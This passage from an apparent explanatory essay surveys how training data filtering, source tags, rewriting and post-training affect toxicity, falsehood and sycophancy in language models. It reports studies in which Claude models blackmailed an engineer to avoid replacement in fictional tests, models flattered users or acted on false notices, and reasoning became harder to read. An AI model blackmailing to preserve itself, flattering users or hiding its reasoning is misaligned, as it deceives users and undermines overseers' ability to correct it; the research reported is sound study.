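| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

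Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same penalty. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar penalties. At a penalty of about 2.9, the 4chan model was much less toxic on the first set and slightly more toxic on the second.

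Preference tuning also worked better on the model with 10 percent 4chan text, lowering its toxicity on the first set to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Fine-tuning on worked examples made little difference. Steering worked best with about 10 percent 4chan text, and toxicity after steering rose again at higher shares. With strong steering, automated attacks succeeded 38.5 percent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 percent against the clean one, but the test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

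### Why more toxic text could make toxicity easier to remove

The explanation Li and colleagues propose is geometric. A model represents concepts as directions in its internal state, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, ignoring its sign.

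Suppose a model's internal state is just two numbers, drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and toxicity, medicine and religion are three lines through the centre. If the lines are evenly spaced, they are 60 degrees apart, and each pair overlaps by cos 60° = 0.5. Moving the state one unit away from toxicity then also moves it half a unit along medicine and half a unit along religion, so steering would disturb what the model writes about both. If toxicity is instead 80 degrees from each of the other two, the overlap is only cos 80° ≈ 0.17, and the same correction moves the state about a third as far along medicine and religion. The drawback is that medicine and religion are now only 20 degrees apart and overlap by 0.94.

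In a tiny artificial model, Li and colleagues found that patterns with little training data were more entangled than the rest, and that adding data brought their entanglement close to the average. A model that has read little toxic text may likewise lack a clear, separate direction for toxicity.

### From toxicity to falsehood

Toxicity is largely a matter of tone, which is visible in the words, but inserting "not" into a sentence about handwriting and personality can turn a myth into a fact without changing its tone. 4chan posts also differ in style from C4, so they are easier to tell apart from it than well-written pseudoscience is from science. A developer can make a reply polite without changing its content, whereas correcting a false reply requires the model to have the correct information. Li and colleagues left features other than toxicity for later work.

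The calculation by Ravfogel and colleagues gives some reason to expect a similar effect for falsehood, since a model gains most from distinguishing true texts from false ones when it reads plenty of both. But it could learn a clear distinction and still classify a popular myth as true.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the need for exposure. Rathi and Radford removed medical content from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, either by discarding whole documents or by blanking out only the medical words and phrases. They then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained on blanked-out text refused health questions twice as often as a model pretrained on the unfiltered text, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained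 without the discarded documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

So a model can learn to recognise a subject it knows almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only has to separate unfamiliar words from familiar ones, whereas toxic writing uses familiar words in toxic ways. Pseudoscience is like toxic writing here, since a false page about vaccines uses mostly the same words as an accurate one. The filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which, like telling good medicine from bad, means making a distinction within medicine.

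Explaining why a false cure fails is also better than refusing to discuss it. When the filtered models did answer health questions, they often made up facts, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The filter had removed accurate medical text too, so this is evidence against broad filters more than against removing only pseudoscience.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried rewriting harmful web pages instead of deleting them. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), then had a Llama model rewrite those scored 1 to 3 in forms such as lessons and podcasts. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with hardly any explanation. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent talks about racism. The researchers turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant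 refuses a harmful request, and into articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations of this text and gave all of them the usual safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests met |
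|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags used while answering | 8.4% |

In the first three rows, removing everything even slightly harmful made the model less safe, while rewriting some of it made the model safer. The later gains are weaker evidence about the effect of keeping bad text, because training on refusals teaches the model exactly what the test measures.

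In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) again found that the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. The team overlapped with the first and used the same rewritten data, so this was not an independent check. The safe-only model also answered 6.0 percent of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7 percent for the model trained with rewritten text from the start, although their average scores on seven general tests were about the same. Under ordinary text generation, the safest models were trained only on safe text for the first 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, with the rewritten pages added after that. Nobody has established why the order matters.

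None of these tests measured false beliefs. The closest evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, in which misleading wording about arrests led models to generate claims of arrests for arson even when the number in the text was correct. A rewritten page therefore has to correct the misleading account as well as the figures. A page about the herbal tonic, for example, would have to add that people who took nothing recovered slightly more often. The rewriting model can add this only if it has learned that fact or can look it up, so it would probably do worst on obscure cures, where good rebuttals are most needed.

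Rewriting also takes a lot of computation. Maini and colleagues produced 100 billion tokens of rewritten text with a model of 8 billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes about a quarter as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-weight model on 600 billion tokens. The fraction would be much smaller for a large commercial model, because a larger model takes more computation to train but the rewriting takes the same amount.

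### Source addresses

Marking a page with its source takes far less work. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They trained the model to predict the text after the address, but not the address itself. For the last tenth of pretraining, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

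Suppose 30 percent of all documents about smashing a mirror predict seven years of bad luck. A third of the documents come from sites about omens, and 80 percent of those make the prediction, compared with 5 percent of the documents from other sites. A model trained without addresses does best by giving the superstition a probability of 30 percent everywhere. If each document starts with its site's address, the model does best by predicting 80 percent after an omen site's address and 5 percent after any other, which lowers its average penalty from 0.61 to 0.30. The model can therefore learn the superstition in full and still rarely repeat it after the address of a reliable site.

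This advantage can disappear when a question comes without an address. The best prediction is then again a mixture of both kinds of site, unless the question's wording resembles one of them. A developer who marks sources therefore has to add the mark of a good source to each question, or use post-training to make the model answer as if the mark were there.

Gao and colleagues found that a model with 1.6 billion weights trained on 160 billion tokens with web addresses matched the average test score of one trained on 240 billion tokens without them. It scored 38.5 percent on TruthfulQA, up from 35.2 percent for the same amount of training text without addresses. TruthfulQA has only about 800 questions, so the difference could be chance, and the 240-billion-token model scored 37.8 percent. On common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9 percent when a trivia site's address came before the question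 and 53.6 percent when 4chan's did.

Replacing each address with a random string during training worked just as well on average, so the benefit comes from marking which pages belong together rather than from the meaning of the name. The model may then learn which groups are useful, much as the model of Krasheninnikov and colleagues learned to rely on text carrying one of two meaningless labels.

Later results are mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that addresses sped up training but that quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores did help, but that combining them with addresses brought no further gain. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that marks improve performance on long prompts but not on short ones. That is discouraging here, because people often ask about myths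 in one short sentence.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether marking useful text helps a model remember it when it is surrounded by junk. They trained models on biographies of invented people. One-eighth of the tokens described people who appeared often enough to learn, and the rest were junk, describing people who hardly ever reappeared. The junk reduced the number of useful facts a model of a given size could store by a factor of up to 20. Adding the same special token before every useful biography limited the reduction to a factor of about two, and also training on each fact three times as often removed the remaining loss.

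The junk in this experiment was useless but not false, and it never contradicted the useful text. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 biographies in many wordings did not impair the model's learning of other facts. A widely copied conspiracy theory is more like this repetitive junk, so the main worry is that the model will repeat it, not that the model will learn less from other text.

Marking pages with their web addresses is practical because nobody has to judge which pages are true. But a site name gives little information about a page on a site like Reddit, which hosts gardening advice, conspiracy theories and people debunking them, sometimes in the same forum. Full page addresses would at least separate the forums, and they worked about as well as site names for Gao and colleagues.

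### Quality tags

A tag can instead record a judgment about each passage. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in a corpus for toxicity, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence based on its score. They trained a small model, with only 124 million weights, to predict both kinds of sentence, then prompted it with the "good" marker when they wanted an answer.

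Tagging reduced the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Discarding the worst documents also worked well, but the tags reduced toxicity more and did less harm to the model's general abilities. Adding the tags only towards the end of training worked less well than using them throughout. Maini and colleagues found the same for a warning tag scattered through harmful passages. While the model wrote, their program looked at several possible continuations and dropped the half most likely to lead to the tag. After training on mathematics, models that had learned the tag in pretraining complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 30 percent for models that had learned it only in fine-tuning.

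It is less clear that tags are better than keeping the text without them. Li and colleagues compared their 10 percent model with one trained on passages labeled as toxic or non-toxic in plain words. With only an instruction or label in the prompt, the model trained with labels was less toxic on the first set of prompts (19.0 against 29.1) but more toxic on the second (30.1 against 24.8).

Tags for false claims could be only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them, and classifiers often mistake rebuttals for the claims they refute. A wrong tag does less damage than a wrong deletion, because the model still reads the page and later training can change how it uses the tag. However, a model whose output always starts from the "good" tag would still tend to avoid writing rebuttals like those tagged "bad".

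### Putting a claim next to its correction

A third kind of mark is an explanation in ordinary language. Its position matters because a model predicts text from left to right. If a page states that magnets cure arthritis and refutes the claim two paragraphs later, the model learns to produce the claim just as it would from an advertisement, and the refutation affects only what it learns to write afterward. If the sentence begins "Trials have not supported the popular belief that", the model learns to produce the claim after words that reject it. Maini and colleagues followed this principle when they asked for warnings before sensitive ideas and for sentences that were safe to read on their own.

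Rathi and Radford let models read medical passages during training but did not train them to predict those passages. The models learned less about medicine, as intended. A developer could treat a quoted myth the same way, so that the model learns only the reply, but nobody seems to have tried this on rebuttals. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) instead proposes showing models labelled falsehoods later in training.

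### Filtering, keeping and marking compared

In the table, "tested" means there are experiments on toxic, harmful or technical text, or on artificial errors, and "argued" means the entry rests on reasoning. No experiment seems to have compared the three policies on conspiracy theories or pseudoscience.

| | Filtering | Keeping without marks | Keeping with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Fewer, if the rebuttals stay (argued) | Follow the balance of the corpus until post-training (tested) | Fewer after a reliable mark (argued; tested for toxicity) |
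| Ability to rebut | Can recognise a removed subject (tested) but has less to say about it (argued) | Better at recognising toxicity (tested), perhaps also at rebutting falsehoods (argued) | About the same as without marks (argued) |
| Cost | Under 1 percent of training computation (tested), plus lost rebuttals (argued) | None in pretraining, more correction later (argued) | Almost none for addresses (tested), much more for rewriting (argued) |
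| Safeguards removed | Technical knowledge stays missing through long retraining (tested) | More toxic than a model trained on clean text (tested) | Safer after harmless fine-tuning (tested), but anyone with the weights could ask for "bad" text (argued) |

Filtering has its clearest advantage in the last row, though more for precise knowledge than for general tendencies. That advantage probably outweighs the loss of some background knowledge when the text promotes a dangerous cure that few people have refuted. The case for keeping the text is stronger for astrology or moon-landing conspiracy theories, because a chatbot has to talk to people who believe them. Adding source addresses takes little enough work to try on the whole corpus. Developers have little reason to keep everything unmarked unless they are confident in their post-training, since Li and colleagues' models were better only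 after correction.

The policies can also be combined. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests adding good examples, giving bad ones more context and filtering out only the most harmful. Its good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. For contaminated mindware, the equivalent would be an account of someone who takes a conspiracy theory seriously, checks the evidence and finds the mistake.

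To choose between the policies on better grounds, researchers could train models on the same corpus with the pseudoscience removed, left alone, marked by source or rewritten. They would need to test each model on plain questions and on conversations with believers, before and after fine-tuning away its safeguards. If the model trained without pseudoscience answered believers as well as the others did, the main argument for keeping the text would fail.

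## Correcting a model after pretraining

Some false claims will get past any filter or mark, so developers also have to correct the base model. Ordinary post-training does some of this, since chat models score well above comparable base models on TruthfulQA. Developers can also target accuracy more directly in several ways.

### What each method changes

Fine-tuning on good answers uses the same penalty as pretraining, −log *p*, but applies it only to the words of the answer. If the question in an example is whether magnets cure arthritis, and the answer is that trials have found no benefit, training makes that answer more probable after that question and, the developer hopes, after similar questions. The model learns by imitating the examples, so whoever writes them has to know the truth.

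Preference tuning works from comparisons. In the standard theory, each answer has a score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Training moves the model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength *β* keeps it close to where it started. At the best balance, training multiplies the odds of giving answer A rather than B by e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/*β*), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the answers' scores. If raters prefer the accurate answer 60 percent of the time and *β* is 0.1, a common setting, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that gave the accurate answer one time in five before training would then give it 94 percent of the time. Real training seldom gets that far, but a slight preference among raters can still change a model's answers a great deal.

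Developers can also check answers against a key and reward the correct ones. The penalty for wrong answers then determines when the model should guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a model that is right with probability *p* raises its expected score by answering only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, it should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. With *k* = 4, it should answer only when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. But if the key lists a popular myth as the correct answer, the reward makes the model more likely to repeat the myth.

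Steering, which Li and colleagues used to reduce toxicity, doesn't change a model's weights. To steer towards truth, a researcher can average the internal states that true statements produce, subtract the average for false statements, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's internal state while it writes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers at Anthropic steered its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to recognise that it was being tested. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* summarises related attempts to read what a model represents as true even when its output is false. Steering can't supply information that a model lacks, and if the model represents a myth as true, steering towards "truth" would make it repeat the myth more.

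Some developers write down principles for how a model should behave, then use them to write or grade training examples. The principles affect the weights through the other kinds of training. An instruction given at answer time, such as a warning that some messages may be false, does not change the weights. A developer can update it in minutes at almost no cost, but it works only while it is in the prompt.

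### A small dose of labelled falsehoods

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* borrows the idea of inoculation from psychology. The researchers collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They added 30,609 ordinary questions with correct answers, so that the false claims made up 5 percent of the examples, and fine-tuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights on the mixture.

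On average, the models' scores on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1 to 52.5 percent. They rejected 76.0 percent of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8 percent, and their scores on a test of general knowledge fell by only half a point. The researchers also varied the dose for one of the models, Mistral-7B.

| Share of false claims in training | TruthfulQA | New false claims rejected | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
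| None (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The first row is a poor control because the original model had no extra training. A fairer comparison would use a model fine-tuned on the 30,609 ordinary questions alone. Still, the steady rise from 2 to 10 percent suggests that the false claims contributed, since all of those models trained on ordinary questions too.

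A more serious problem is that the researchers tested rejection only on false claims. Every claim in the dose was false and came with a correction, so a model could learn to contradict every claim it reads and score 100 percent. TruthfulQA can't rule this out, because a denial is often the right answer there, and the general knowledge test doesn't ask models to accept or reject claims. The paper mentions the risk that a model might refuse to discuss vaccines, but it reports no test on true claims, so these results don't show whether the training made the models doubt true statements as well. Adding 200 true claims in the same format would have answered the question.

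The gain carried over partly to other subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84 percent of new false health claims, 69 percent of false claims about science and 62 percent of those about politics. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the language of misinformation, such as false presuppositions and invented citations, as well as particular facts. A general tendency to reject claims, true or false, would produce the same result. Some of the patterns they list are also common in honest writing. Careful authors use "some experts believe" to report a disagreement, and a model that learned to distrust the phrase would be judging by style, as the quality filters do.

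The comparison with inoculation is also loose. These models' pretraining data probably already contained many of the claims, so the treatment is closer to a correction than to an advance warning.

### Training models not to act on false messages

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included the two comparisons missing from the immunization experiment. The researchers tested five models that can use tools, for example to make a payment, send a message or change a calendar. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini generated 196 false notices, such as a request to pay a fee or an announcement of a new meeting place, and the researchers paired each with a genuine notice from the same invented organisation. Each model first rated how credible a notice was, from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to act on the notice, and the researchers recorded whether it did so with simulated tools.

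Rating a notice as untrustworthy often made little difference to whether a model acted on it. Depending on the model, they still acted on 27 to 99 percent of the false notices they rated 3 or lower. When the researchers reworded notices to look more like scams, average credibility fell by almost a full point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Changing the user's request had a larger effect. When the user just forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by nearly half, but correct actions on genuine notices fell about as much.

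Some of these cases are not clearly mistakes of belief. A model can't check whether an invented office has moved its meeting, and a human assistant might also follow a direct request despite some doubts. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every false request for payments or passwords, but acted on 48 percent of the false notices about schedules and places, which it had rated 1.7 on average. Its responses seem to have depended more on the danger of the action than on the credibility of the message.

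A short warning in the prompt reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models, compared with an unrelated message of the same length. Two longer versions, which added examples of misleading messages and explained what was wrong with them, did no better than the plain warning. This is a reason to doubt that inoculation in models depends on refuted examples, at least when they are only in the prompt. The warning also made some models less useful. Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29 to 7 percent, but its correct actions on genuine notices fell from 89 to 48 percent.

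Kanaan and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct actions. Control models had the same amount of training on genuine notices alone. The researchers trained each version three times and tested it on 203 genuine requests and 204 real attacks taken from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages.

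| Model and test | False messages acted on: original | Genuine-only training | Full training | Genuine requests met: original | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

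Training the control group to carry out genuine requests made those models act on almost every false one, so ordinary helpfulness training can remove a model's caution. The full training reversed this effect and worked against real attacks, even though the notices used in training were machine-written.

The training made Gemma more reluctant to act on genuine messages but hardly changed Llama's willingness to do so. How much that matters depends on how common false messages are. If 10 in 1,000 messages are false, and the model rates every message before acting, the training would stop Gemma from acting on about 7 of the false ones, but also from carrying out about 135 genuine requests that it used to get right. For Llama, the figures would be 5 and 9. These figures measure only whether a model acts, and a model can decline to act on a message without rating it as less credible.

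Much of the protection disappeared when nobody asked the models to rate the message first. Llama's remaining benefit varied so much between training runs that it could have been chance. The loss on genuine requests also disappeared. The training seems to have taught these models to be cautious mainly after someone raises the question of credibility, which people seldom do in ordinary use.

### Whether correction reaches the reasoning

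A correction can change a model's answers without changing how it works through a problem. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, retraining restored the true capitals in direct answers but not in the guessing game. Ordinary post-training may only hide a tendency, since a Gemma model agreed more with conspiracy statements once its safeguards were removed.

The most detailed evidence on what makes a correction carry over to new situations comes from work on models' conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model can avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misconduct over three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant's answers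 in the training examples also included explicit ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, even though the assistant made the right choice in both sets of examples.

Training on three million tokens of conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice was essential. When Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's principles before training, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

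Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about those principles, along with stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, and in others the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes science fiction about dangerous machines. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, a model corrected only in chat could also fall back on web pseudoscience when it writes a report or uses tools for a task.

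Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. He reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Training on near-copies of the test did little to improve results on their broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike the test. Even after training on the documents, one of their better methods, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, much as a student might recite a doctrine without adopting it.

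Neither study concerns pseudoscience, and lessons about facts may generalize differently from lessons about conduct. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong needs few new facts to recognize what is wrong with sabotage, but learning that magnets don't help arthritis doesn't help it judge claims about fluoride. A way of reasoning could carry over, such as asking how many people recovered without taking a herbal tonic. For a fair test, researchers could train one model to advise users on how to judge health claims, with reasons, and another to give only verdicts on the same claims. They could then give both models new claims, some of them true, and tasks in which a claim is relevant but unmentioned.

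Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check whether a correction changed more than the model's answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a false premise could influence the result without appearing in the text.

### When training rewards agreement

Post-training can also make a model affirm false beliefs that it would otherwise reject. People tend to like answers that agree with them. If 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that confirms their view, the earlier arithmetic applies in reverse, and a model that used to agree with mistaken users 20 percent of the time could end up agreeing 94 percent of the time. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy".

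Sycophancy in language models became widely known in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users extravagantly. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* reports that the updated model urged users to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions, and that OpenAI missed the problem in testing before release and learned of it from users. The episode shows that a routine update can make a model sycophantic, but not how often this model confirmed delusions or conspiracy theories.

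A 2025 study by Ruohao Guo, Wei Xu and Alan Ritter, whose title begins "How to protect yourself from 5G radiation?", found that a model may reinforce a question's false premise even when it has the relevant facts. Kanaan and colleagues cite this study and work by Shan Chen and colleagues on medical misinformation, in which models acted on premises that they had enough knowledge to reject. Jia and colleagues found the same tendency with disputed health claims.

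For a person with delusions, the danger probably grows as the conversation goes on. Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are sending coded messages through their porch light, and the model replies that this must be frightening and asks what the messages say. The model then continues from a text in which the assistant has already accepted the story, which makes further acceptance more likely. To the user, the reply also looks like independent confirmation. Single-question tests would miss this increase in danger.

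A model that agrees with a believer in a theory may tell the next user, a sceptic, that the theory is nonsense. Its agreement therefore does not show that it has the belief, even in the limited sense of a stable pattern of answers. Researchers can check whether the answers are stable by asking the same question as a believer, as a sceptic and with no opinion stated. If the answer changes with the user, cleaning the corpus will do little good, because the fault lies in post-training, which rewarded agreement.

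Developers can reduce such faults with more training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the gains held on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. These methods also did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But this approach needs a good benchmark. A benchmark for contaminated beliefs would have to include cases where the user is right, or the agents could score well by training a model to contradict everyone.

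### What developers say they train for

The two developers with the best-known published principles ask for accuracy and warn against flattery. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* requires Claude to assert only what it believes to be true and to express as much confidence as the evidence supports. Claude should engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering "empty validation". Giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy counts as a breach of honesty. On political and social topics, Claude should keep to the facts and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

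The document allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot can predict anything, because the context makes clear that the answer describes a practice. The user can always ask separately whether tarot works. Questions about alternative medicine call for more care because of the possible harm. The distinction is sensible, but a model that followed it could lose points on TruthfulQA for describing the character of Libras.

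Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position. This would help when an agency is wrong or slow, though it conflicts with Levy's advice that non-experts should defer to experts. The rule improves on deference for a model that has learned good habits of reasoning, but a model with a conspiratorial outlook could use it to dismiss every authority that disagreed with it.

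OpenAI's rules are broadly similar. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes a model that is objective by default, will explore any topic from any perspective, and gives critical feedback when appropriate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules including "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty". OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of its guidelines. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes another rule, that the model should fairly represent "significant viewpoints from reliable sources" without taking an editorial stance. How the model should treat astrology under this rule depends on whether an astrologer counts as a reliable source.

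A model can fall short of the aims in these documents, and even measuring its political balance takes judgment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares an Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-5 as graders on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded neutral and helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

### Whose idea of balance

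The same training that removes false beliefs from a model can also give it a company's opinions, and nothing in the methods prevents this. Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach Claude its principles, and Slocum and colleagues used it to teach Llama the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Preference tuning likewise amplifies whatever the raters prefer, whether or not they are right.

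Governments can influence training too. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". According to Fortune (2025), the order names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI, and the White House official responsible for AI accused Anthropic of promoting liberal ideology. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Both sides say they want truthful models, but a company that sells to the government now has a financial reason to adopt the government's view of which answers are ideological.

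An uncorrected model would reproduce whatever balance of opinion its corpus happened to contain, so it would not be neutral. The objection is also weaker for claims such as those made for magnet therapy, which people of any politics can test, than for questions that mix facts with moral judgments. The greatest risk is that someone will declare a settled question open or an open one settled. Published principles help outsiders notice this only if the principles are specific. A list of the claims a developer trains its models to reject would change when a question was reclassified, but a rule that models should represent "significant viewpoints" would stay the same.
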